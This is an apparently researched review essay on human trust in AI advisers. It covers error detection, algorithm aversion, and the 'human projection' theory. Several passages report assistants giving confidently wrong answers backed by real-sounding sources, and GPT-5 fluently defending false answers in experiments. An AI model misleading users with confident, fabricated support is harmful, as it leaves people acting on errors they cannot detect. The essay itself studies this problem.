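In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), participants answered seven questions and could consult a chat assistant or ignore it. Nobody instructed the assistant to win an argument. The questions were in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

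Study 1 had 359 participants in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) available beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Those participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

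These figures suggest that participants recognised about one wrong answer in five, but 79.8% overstates the assistant's effect. The wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants counted as following the assistant would have made the same mistake without it. Accuracy is a better measure of the effect. Participants working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong, including questions on which they never consulted it. Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

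Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even though around half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. It should have been lower if participants had been noticing the errors and holding them against the assistant.

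In Study 3, half of the 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. This brought them closer to the situation of the 2015 participants. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed more of the correct answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), although algorithm aversion would lead one to expect them to follow fewer.

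So pay and feedback made people more selective rather than more averse. However, the percentages cover only questions on which participants chose to consult the assistant, so they would leave out anyone who had given up on it. Shaw and Nave also introduced the payment and the feedback together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Much of the improvement may have come from trying harder, since accuracy on questions without the assistant also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Even the paid participants were less accurate when the assistant was wrong (45.5%) than when they had no assistant.

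Across all three studies, when participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and got the question right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but got the question wrong 7.1% of the time. Some participants in Study 2 had only 30 seconds per question, which made them even less likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. A careful person can solve these puzzles without knowing any facts, which is rarely possible when the question is about a market share or a point of pension law.

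### Looking for faults

Unlike these experiments, *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026) made looking for errors the participants' task. The researchers asked 254 people in the US to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses, and to flag any they found. The participants held 551 conversations with it, mostly on topics related to their everyday use. They often failed to find the problems they expected, and afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before.

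Finding no fault in a chatbot justifies more trust only if the test was a good one, and participants' tests generally weren't. According to *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the study from the University of Maryland, where one of the study's leaders works, participants looked for obvious problems such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb isn't evidence that it is free of subtler biases or accurate on other subjects. Participants also took a professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations as signs of reliability.

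Trust rose whether or not people had found a problem, which is harder to explain because it seems to contradict the prediction that noticing errors lowers reliance. Participants may have expected to find more problems than they did, so even those who found one or two may have been pleasantly surprised. Tolsdorf and colleagues think that people judged the chatbot by how useful and capable it seemed, and a long conversation provides plenty of evidence of that. The study measured what people thought of the chatbot, not whether they followed its advice. It also concerned bias and unfairness as much as factual mistakes, and people may not count a biased answer against a chatbot's competence. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more scrutiny by ordinary users leads to more distrust.

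### Complaints in real conversations

Records of real use avoid artificial tasks, though they show only what users typed. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat. This collection was made in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. The researchers had a newer language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judge whether each conversation had gone wrong and whether the user had shown any sign of noticing.

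The model detected a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of these failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the other 9% were mixed. In one common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. The assistant often supports the answer with real-sounding sources and very specific details.

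Between a fifth and a half of failures drew some visible reaction, and users probably noticed others without saying so. The lower figure, 21%, is therefore not a detection rate. The most frequent pattern was the user abruptly leaving, and some of those users had surely noticed that the answer was bad. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to object after reading the answer. Among the other conversations, 50% of failures drew no overt sign. "Failure" here also covers much more than false statements, including answers that missed what the user wanted.

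These chats involved the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also had newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The newer models failed considerably less often, but the vast majority of their failures were still invisible. That invisibility is much less informative than the drop in failures, because the users had written their only message before the new answers existed and could not have reacted to them.

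*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), by the same researchers, examined whether skilled users catch more failures. It used a language model to rate how skilfully each user worked with the assistant in about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. Among the most skilled users, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of the failures were visible. Among the least skilled, the figures were 24% and 12%. Multiplying these rates gives a visible failure in about 38% of the most skilled users' conversations and about 3% of the least skilled users'.

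Part of the contrast comes from how skill was defined: critical assessment and repeated refinement were rated as skill, and passive acceptance as the lack of it. Users who push back have more visible failures. The skilled users also set harder tasks, at which the assistant failed more often. Whatever the cause, the users who saw by far the most failures were also the most engaged, which is hard to reconcile with a simple theory of aversion. Errors may still have driven some users away, since anyone who gave up on the assistant altogether would be missing from later records. But the pattern suggests that most people see few failures to react to, and that those who see many are an unusual group.

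### How much a noticed error would have to count

People react when they know that an answer was wrong. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants learned whether a chatbot's answer had been correct and then rated how likely they were to recommend it to others. The average rating was 3.32 after a correct answer and 1.60 after an incorrect one, and correctness had a larger effect than anything else in the study. It is unclear whether such reactions can make up for the errors that users never discover.

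A hypothetical calculation, not taken from any of the studies, shows how heavily users would have to weigh the errors they notice to make up for the ones they miss. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and a user notices one error in five and counts the missed errors as correct answers. Out of 100 answers, 10 are wrong, but the user notices only 2 of them. If each noticed error counts once, the user thinks the assistant is 98% accurate. To bring this estimate down to the true 90%, the 2 noticed errors would have to count as about 10.9 errors, or roughly 5.4 each.

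In general,

perceived accuracy = (1 − (1 − *a*)*d*) ÷ (1 − (1 − *a*)*d* + *w*(1 − *a*)*d*).

The top line is the share of answers that look correct, and the bottom line adds the noticed errors, each multiplied by its weight. Perceived accuracy falls below true accuracy only if

*w* > (1 − (1 − *a*)*d*) ÷ (*ad*).

For an assistant that is 90% accurate, the thresholds are as follows.

| Detection rate | Weight above which users underestimate the assistant |
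|---|---|
| 1 (every error) | 1 |
| 0.5 (half) | about 2.1 |
| 0.2 (one in five) | about 5.4 |

Under the simpler rule given earlier, *d* × *w* = 1, the last two thresholds would be 2 and 5. They are a little higher here because an error that counts several times also increases the number of answers the user has in mind.

Participants in the 2015 experiments noticed every error, so giving errors any extra weight would have made them underestimate the model. A chat user who notices only one error in five could count each one as almost five errors and still overestimate the assistant's accuracy. If that user counted each noticed error as roughly 0.9 of an error, as the 2015 participants seem to have done, they would estimate the assistant's accuracy at about 98%.

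None of the studies measured how often users detect ordinary errors, but several allow a rough estimate. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about 27% of the wrong answers they received. Jones and colleagues' students, whose own answers contradicted the assistant's, resisted 43% of its false claims in the first conversation of Experiments 1 and 2. In the WildChat records, users gave some overt sign of a problem after 21% of all failures and 50% of those in longer conversations. At rates in this range, users would have to give each error they noticed a weight of about 2 to 5 before they began to underestimate a 90% accurate assistant.

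This applies to what users believe, but their beliefs do not determine what they do, as the bets in the first 2015 experiment showed. A chat user could overestimate an assistant and still prefer to ask a colleague.

The calculation also leaves out correct answers that users mistake for errors, which could matter a great deal. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first study rejected 7.3% of correct answers and 20.2% of wrong ones. Suppose people judged a 90% accurate assistant the same way, and that rejecting an answer means believing it is wrong. Out of 100 answers, they would reject about 2 of the 10 wrong ones and 6 or 7 of the 90 correct ones. They would put the assistant's accuracy at about 91%, close to the true 90%, but about three quarters of the answers they counted as errors would be correct.

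## Whether machines lose more trust than people for the same errors

Chat users who miss most of an assistant's errors would underestimate it only if they gave the ones they noticed a lot of weight. They might do this if the second prediction of the algorithm aversion literature is right, which is that people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. The 2015 experiments did not settle this, because the model and the humans never made the same mistakes. Several later experiments have found that machines do lose more trust. It is less clear that people treat machines unfairly, partly because they often trust machines more to begin with.

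### Disliking algorithms and losing trust in them

Suppose people follow 70% of a machine's advice and 50% of a person's, and after both make the same mistakes, the figures fall to 50% and 45%. The machine has lost 20 points and the person 5, as predicted, but people still follow the machine slightly more often. A researcher who measured reliance only at the end would report no aversion. The same measurement could also show aversion that errors did not cause, because people who dislike machines from the outset might follow only 30% of a machine's advice and then lose no more confidence in it after an error than they would in a person.

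Testing the prediction therefore takes four measurements:

extra loss for the machine = (machine before − machine after) − (person before − person after).

Many studies take only two measurements, one for each adviser, and reviews often group the results under a single name. For example, in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) count a preference for human forecasters "in the abstract", without clear evidence about who performs better, as a "softer" form of algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues contributed to the confusion. In their 2015 paper, they cite earlier experiments in which people preferred human forecasts, gave more weight to human input, and judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person. They call all of this algorithm aversion, then remark that such research does not explain when people reject a better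 algorithm.

For chat assistants, the trust users lose after seeing errors matters more than any initial dislike. People who refuse to try an assistant never see its mistakes, and daily users have presumably overcome any reluctance they had.

### Why a machine's error might count for more

The best-known explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), a dissertation comparing human and automated advice, traces this idea to Madhavan and Wiegmann, who called it the perfect automation schema. Under this schema, people expect a machine to be rigid, reliable and consistent, and a person to be adaptable but fallible, so a mistake contradicts their beliefs about the machine but not about the person. The theory is attractive because it explains both why people initially follow automated advice more than human advice and why they cut back more sharply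 after it goes wrong, which is the pattern in most of the studies Prahl reviews.

The 2015 participants who had not seen the model's forecasts greatly overestimated its accuracy, however, but did not think it was perfect. A milder version of the theory, in which people expect more of a machine than it delivers, fits them better. How well it fits chat users depends on what they have heard about chatbots. Those who already know that chatbots make things up expect less, so an error should disappoint them less.

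Another possible explanation is that people assume a machine is pre-programmed and will repeat its mistake, whereas a person who gives bad advice can adjust next time. Prahl describes the mistake as a "red flag" about the machine's future advice. If the assumption is true, the harsher judgment is partly justified, because an error by a program that never changes is better evidence about its next answer than a slip by a tired colleague. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, that people might think a machine-learning algorithm, which can improve, is more likely to make a near-perfect forecast than a fixed algorithm with the same record, though he had not tested this. Chat assistants should benefit from this if users believe the next version will be better.

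Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, offer an explanation for algorithm aversion that doesn't require people to hold machines to a stricter standard than humans. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between missing by 10 and by 12. People with this attitude will take a risk for a chance at a near-perfect answer.

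A made-up example shows how this can favour a worse forecaster. A program misses by 4 every time. A person is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half, for an average miss of 5. Suppose the displeasure a miss causes equals the square root of its size. The program's misses then cause a displeasure of 2 each time, while the person's forecasts cause either 0 or about 3.2, an average of 1.6. As Dietvorst told Chicago Booth, human forecasters "could knock it out of the park", and here the chance of an exact forecast makes the person more satisfying to rely on despite being less accurate.

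In experiments where two models had the same average performance, participants preferred the one more likely to make a perfect or near-perfect forecast, although it was also more likely to be badly wrong. They would also pay more to upgrade to such a model. In other studies, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As the researchers made the outcome harder to predict, more participants chose their own forecasts, including some who recognised that the algorithm did better on average.

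This theory explains why people turn to human forecasters, but it does not imply that they judge the same error more harshly when a machine makes it. Chat assistants give many answers that are entirely right and a few that are badly wrong, so their record is more like the person's in the example than the program's. If diminishing sensitivity were the main cause of algorithm aversion, people should therefore be fairly tolerant of chat assistants, except on questions where nobody can be exactly right, such as next year's house prices.

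Dietvorst has also argued, according to another article from Chicago Booth, that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets some performance target, when they should ask whether it would do better than the human. In one study, participants who had heard that the algorithm usually missed their goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed it would beat their own. An algorithm can miss such a target by making errors that a person would also have made. But the argument assumes that the human is the default. Someone who asks ChatGPT about everything may have made the assistant the default, and might then demand more of a colleague who offers a second opinion.

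### Experiments that compare the two

*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) provides some of the clearest evidence that machines lose more trust than people for the same errors. Participants in its forecasting experiment did not generally use human advice more than automated advice. After receiving bad advice, however, they reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human one. Initial dislike of the automated adviser therefore cannot explain the difference. Participants also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, although they had no relationship with that person. This might have made them readier to excuse the human's mistakes, but the finding doesn't show that it did.

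Prahl later found that the penalty depends on whether the machine replaced a person or another machine. In the dissertation's second study, participants made ten forecasts with one adviser and ten more with a new one. They initially used an automated adviser more if it had replaced a person than if it had replaced another automated adviser, but they used it less after bad advice. Prahl suggests that replacing a person with a machine makes people think about how the two differ, which raises their expectations of the machine. An employee whose company replaced its help desk with a chatbot might therefore react more strongly to an error than someone who chose to install the same chatbot at home.

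In a third study, participants who had to divide food between refugee camps rated automated advisers that had replaced humans as less expert and less useful. However, the replacement had no significant effect on how much advice they used, so their ratings showed a stronger aversion than their forecasts did.

The evidence most often cited on the other side comes from Logg and colleagues, who found algorithm appreciation in several quite different tasks. They gave all participants in a task the same advice, the average of earlier participants' estimates, and varied only the label. Since averaging is a simple algorithm, they could truthfully attribute the advice to an algorithm or to other people. The table shows the average weight that participants gave the advice.

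| What participants estimated | Labelled "algorithm" | Labelled as from people |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight (202 participants) | 45% | 30% |
| Songs' positions in the charts (215) | 37% | 21% |
| How attractive someone would find a date (286) | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating task. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it about 11 points less. The belief that people dislike algorithms was evidently common among researchers who study judgment.

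A further experiment reused the airline task from 2015. Before seeing any forecasts, 88% of participants chose to bet on the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. People's attachment to their own judgment therefore explains part of what looks like distrust of machines. Expertise can have a similar effect. The 70 national security professionals tested by Logg and colleagues gave little weight to advice from any source, and were less accurate than members of the public who had received the algorithm's advice.

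None of this contradicts the second prediction, because participants gave their answers before learning how accurate the advice was. Logg and colleagues make this point, and note that people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model err were also willing to use it. Their results show that people often start out trusting the machine more. Logg and colleagues also mention a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err. That finding counts against the idea that errors make people switch to humans. But the machine could still have lost more trust than a human would have, if its initial lead was large enough.

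The experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion: When Do People Abandon AI After Seeing It Err?* directly challenge the idea that machines lose more trust than people for the same errors. Participants chose between an AI and a human forecaster for statistical predictions after learning about an earlier error by one or both of them. Algorithm aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. When both had made the same error, participants did not abandon the AI.

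These experiments also count against the perfection theory. Participants turned away from the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, not because it had done worse than they expected of an AI. The paper's conclusion is that people rationally update their view of who is more competent and choose accordingly.

This could explain why the 2015 participants who had watched only the model rejected it. They saw it make large errors and may have assumed they would do better. It explains much less well why those who had watched both forecasters also rejected the model, since most of them had seen it forecast more accurately. The finding that "participants do not abandon the AI" describes which forecaster they preferred afterwards. If most people favoured the AI at first, it could lose more support than the human after an identical error and still be preferred. The experiments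 therefore weaken the claim that seeing errors makes people turn to humans, but they don't rule out that machines lose more trust than humans for the same error.

### Two meta-analyses of attitudes to AI

Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies, which may help resolve disagreements between them. Two large ones appeared in 2025. Both express results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). A negative *d* here means people respond less favourably to AI, and a value of 0.2 in either direction is conventionally considered small.

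*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People prefer AI to humans only when they see the AI as more capable and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to them, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the result, *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). Patients may therefore prefer a doctor to a more accurate skin cancer detection system because they want someone to consider their particular circumstances.

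One version of the analysis split the decisions at the median on both factors and gave these averages:

| | Little need for personalisation | Great need for personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Individual studies differ greatly even within one cell of the table. In the top left cell, the only one with a positive average, Qin and colleagues estimate that 80% of comparable studies would have effects between −0.26 and 0.66, a range that includes noticeable aversion. A chat assistant doesn't belong in any single cell, because the same person may ask it to convert a recipe to metric units and then ask it whether to leave a marriage.

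The analysis cannot show how people react to errors. It includes the 2015 experiments and Prahl and Van Swol's, in which participants saw advice go wrong, alongside studies of job interviews, restaurant robots and machine-written news in which there may have been no errors. Qin and colleagues tested whether the results varied with factors such as the type of AI, study quality and the country's unemployment rate, but not with whether participants had seen the AI make a mistake. The newest articles they included date from 2022, so the analysis also provides little evidence about people who have grown used to ChatGPT.

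Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in two decades of experiments on consumers. The average effect size was −0.21. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than one to the alternative about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People reacted worst to robots and other embodied AI, and worse in transport and public safety than in business.

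Responses to AI have become less negative over time, especially judgments of competence and performance, and aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also weaker in more realistic studies. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

The trend is in how favourably people respond to AI, not in how much their response changes when it fails, so it doesn't show that people have become more forgiving of AI's errors. If the perfection theory is right, they could even have become less forgiving, because people who now think highly of AI's competence have more to be disappointed about than sceptics did ten years ago.

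### GPT-5 and human advisers with the same record

Of these studies, the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues most closely resembles using a chat assistant, because both the machine and the human advisers argued for their answers in conversation. The researchers recruited American adults online. They paired some of them, with one advising the other, and had the rest discuss the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers chose the answer that the adviser defended, including when the adviser was human. Everyone who received advice also got feedback.

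The adviser was right in either all of the first four conversations or only two of them. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time. Participants were about 90% sure of their original answers in the fifth conversation, but only half of those answers were correct. The table shows how often they switched to the adviser's answer. The top row covers disagreements in the first conversation, when the adviser had no track record, among participants whose adviser was right in two of the first four.

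| Adviser's record | GPT-5 | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 74% | 50% |
| Right four times out of four | 90% | 51% |
| Right twice out of four | 55% | 45% |

The differences within each column of the table look like algorithm aversion. GPT-5 was 35 points less persuasive with two errors on its record than with none, while the human advisers were only 6 points less persuasive. The contrast is just as marked in the odds of persuasion, which fell by a factor of about seven for GPT-5 and 1.3 for the humans. Chance would rarely produce such a difference (p = .002). The human advisers also had room to become less persuasive, since by Jones and colleagues' method, people this sure of their answers would switch by chance only about 5% of the time.

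The table shows no algorithm aversion, since participants followed GPT-5 at least as often as a person with the same record. After two errors, GPT-5 still led by ten points. With 77 and 53 people in the two groups, that lead could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that participants had come to prefer human advice. They followed a person who had always been right no more often than they followed GPT-5 after it had been wrong twice.

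The 35-point gap combines a gain and a loss. Compared with the 74% in the first conversation, GPT-5 gained 16 points after a perfect record and lost 19 after a mixed one. Jones and colleagues emphasize the loss and conclude that trust in language models "starts high and is lost rather than gained". Their planned comparison used a higher starting figure of 83%, from which the rise to 90% was not significant. But as they acknowledge, the advisers behind that figure were mostly defending true answers, which made their task easier. The rise from 74% was significant (p = .041), though less certain in a third version of the comparison (p = .098). The groups were too small to show precisely how much GPT-5 gained from being right and how much it lost from being wrong.

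By a rough standard, participants did not penalize GPT-5 unusually heavily for its errors. A simple way to estimate an adviser's accuracy from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 83% for four right out of four and 50% for two out of four. On questions with two possible answers, 50% is no better than guessing. Participants followed GPT-5 90% of the time after the perfect record and 55% after the mixed one, which is reasonably close to these estimates. They followed the human advisers 51% and 45% of the time, so, oddly, a perfect record did almost nothing to increase reliance on a person.

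A likely reason is that the human advisers often argued badly. They had no special knowledge of the questions, and in about half of the conversations they defended an answer they had not chosen. Even when assigned the correct answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long and used mathematics far more often. Someone who learns that an adviser was right, but remembers a weak argument, may attribute the success to luck. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They thought that human and machine advisers with perfect records had been wrong about equally often, but a good record improved only the machine's rating for reliability.

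Participants with human advisers seem to have judged each argument on its merits. In the last conversation, they adopted the person's answer 65% of the time when it was true and 33% when it was false. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%. The difference between these gaps (32 and 15 percentage points) was not statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that people relied more on the adviser's track record when the arguments were less useful for telling true answers from false ones. GPT-5 defended false answers fluently enough that its past results may have been a better guide than its arguments.

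It is doubtful that the experiment measured an attitude towards machines. The researchers never told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and called both "an advisor". Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 correctly judged it to be an AI, but 53% of those who had talked to a person also thought they had been talking to an AI. Those 53% were about as likely to adopt the adviser's last answer as the participants who recognised a human. The two rates were 51% and 47%, not necessarily in that order, and did not differ significantly.

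The beliefs may still have had some effect. Jones and colleagues suggest that people might see language models as more deterministic than humans, and so treat a model's past answers as a better guide to its next one. In their third experiment, a good record also made an assistant that offered no arguments more persuasive. Among students who received feedback, 25% followed a one-line message from an always-right assistant and 6% followed one from an always-wrong assistant. That contrast was more extreme than four right answers against two, and the researchers did not test one-line messages from a person. To separate the effects of the adviser's identity and its arguments, they would have to show people the same conversations and errors, and label the adviser as human for some and as AI for others.

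## Which noticed errors reduce reliance most

The errors in the 2015 experiments differed only in size, but a chat assistant's errors also differ in kind. It can give the wrong date, cite a source that does not exist, omit a condition that changes the advice, or answer a question that nobody asked. Equally harmful errors may change a user's opinion of the assistant by very different amounts.

People's comments suggest that hallucinations bother them more than factual errors do. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, categorised people's reactions to hallucinations, factual errors and bias. Distrust appeared in about 18% of reactions to a hallucination and 9% of reactions to a factual error. People also more often expected to change how they used AI after a hallucination than after a factual error (15% against 9%), and less often blamed the user's input (4% against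 12%). They were most lenient about bias, which 40% called minor. However, comments are weak evidence about reliance, and these may depend heavily on the particular examples people saw. They also don't explain why one kind of error would bother people more than another.

### Human projection

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people judge an AI's errors the way a teacher judges a pupil's. A teacher starts to doubt that a pupil who gets 7 × 8 wrong can do algebra, but learns little when a pupil gets a hard algebra problem wrong, because most pupils do. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, meaning that people assume tasks are as hard or easy for AI as they are for people.

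Their model has two parts. The first is the teacher's reasoning. The user believes that the AI has a single level of ability, and that its chance of success on a task depends on that ability and the task's difficulty. In a made-up example, a solver is equally likely to be able or weak. An able solver gets 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak solver gets 80% and 20%. The user sees one result and uses the rules of probability to update their belief about the solver's ability.

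| Result seen | How often an able solver does this | How often a weak solver does this | Chance that this solver is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 20% | 75% |

One failure on an easy problem lowers the user's estimate of the chance that the solver is able from 50% to 9%, while a failure on a hard problem lowers it only to 33%. Since the user thinks ability affects every task, the easy failure also lowers the success rate they expect on hard problems from 40% to about 24%.

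None of this is a mistake if "easy" means easy for the solver in question. The second part of the model is where it can go wrong, because users know what is hard for people but not what is hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that they mix the two:

perceived difficulty for the AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for the AI.

Here *λ* (lambda) is the degree of projection, from 0 for none to 1 for someone who judges the AI entirely by human standards. Language models have often failed at tasks people find easy while succeeding at harder ones. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA exam at Wharton but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". A person who could not count those letters would almost certainly fail the exam, so a user who projects fully will badly underestimate the model after seeing the counting mistake.

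Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. Most users know very little about how an AI works, so human performance is a sensible starting point. A user who ignored it would have to learn separately how well the AI does each task, which could take a long time.

### Predictions and delegation

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty differed for humans and AI. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the questions to ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version). It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty. Current models would get nearly all such questions right, so the experiment is evidence about how people form expectations, not about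 what assistants can do today.

Participants were paid for accurately predicting whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, had answered particular questions correctly. On average, they gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of being correct, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, when its actual accuracy did not vary with difficulty. Many participants expected ChatGPT to be perfect on at least some questions, giving it a 100% chance of success in 43% of predictions, compared with 14% of predictions about people.

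They then saw one more result and revised a prediction about a hard question. Failures on easy questions lowered expectations of ChatGPT more than failures on hard ones did, as the model predicts. But the estimated slope implies a difference of only about 5 percentage points between a typical easty question and a typical hard one, compared with about 11 points for a human test-taker. The difference was larger for successes, with a solved hard question raising expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a solved easy one. Projection can therefore produce too much reliance as well as too little, since people who see an assistant do something impressive also expect it to do simple things that it may get wrong.

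The next experiment showed this kind of overreliance. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a person or to an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. People were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. Afterwards participants decided who should answer ten more problems of each type. The best plan was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI.

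Half of the participants worked with an AI named "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and displayed its answers as if someone were typing them. The others worked with a "black box" that had no human references. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. Fifty-five percent of the Morgan group chose the best plan, compared with 73% of the black box group.

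These percentages come from 59 and 58 people, so the gap between 34% and 15% amounts to about eleven participants. In an earlier, larger sample (150 and 159 people), those with the black box also chose the AI for everything less often, but they did not choose the best plan more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that sample misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The black box also lowered participants' initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in choices remained after a statistical adjustment for this.

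By the success rates above, using the AI for everything would yield about 13.2 correct answers out of 20, only slightly fewer than the 14.4 from the best plan. Using people for everything would yield only 10.1. In the theory, people can also keep making this second choice indefinitely, because someone who has given up on an AI sees no more of its answers and so has nothing to correct their opinion of it.

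### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

Unlike maths problems, most questions people ask an assistant have no clear order of difficulty. For these questions, Dreyfuss and Raux consider how strange the answer is instead of how easy the task is. They asked parents how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand a question in the way a chatbot had. An answer with a low rating counts as "unreasonable", even if it is no less useful than another wrong answer.

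The chatbot was Dewey, which answers questions on ParentData.org, a website about pregnancy and parenting. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so its typical failure is a good answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back, which is useless but on topic, or a discussion of baby food, which is unrelated.

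Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real conversations with the chatbot Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were not. One group saw relatively reasonable failures, and the other saw stranger ones that other parents had rated as equally useless. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange failures than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable failures and 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. The difference in use was statistically significant (p = .045), but the numbers of users were small, about 15 in the first group and 6 in the second.

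Both groups were judging the same chatbot after the same number of useless answers, so its accuracy cannot explain the gap. Dreyfuss and Raux also report that users rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful. Their explanation is that Dewey has its own measure of how similar two texts are, and an answer that looks absurd to a parent may have been close to the right one by that measure. They did not test whether chatbots with stranger failures also have higher error rates. If so, some extra caution would be reasonable.

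Dewey's errors are unusually easy to notice, because anyone can see that an answer about baby food does not deal with car seats. Many errors by ordinary chat assistants are hard to notice. The wrong market share that Evans found is a mistake a hurried analyst might make, so it would probably count as reasonable on Dreyfuss and Raux's scale. He still lost confidence in the whole table, which shows that an error can reduce confidence without being strange, though strangeness may add to the effect.

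### Easy and hard errors outside mathematics

Research on automation had found a similar effect before chat assistants existed. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had participants search for targets with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In another, it erred on difficult trials only or on both kinds. Participants who saw the aid err on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials. They performed worse because they rejected the aid's advice where they most needed it. Missing a target and reporting one that was not there had similar effects.

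Anthis and colleagues expected the same result with generative AI but did not find it. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of the kind used in project plans, each from a prompt supposedly written by someone else. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. It failed on either the simplest diagrams, such as three boxes in a row, or the most complex, which had up to seven boxes and a fork. Participants predicted each result before seeing it, and at the end they saw a summary of the tool's record.

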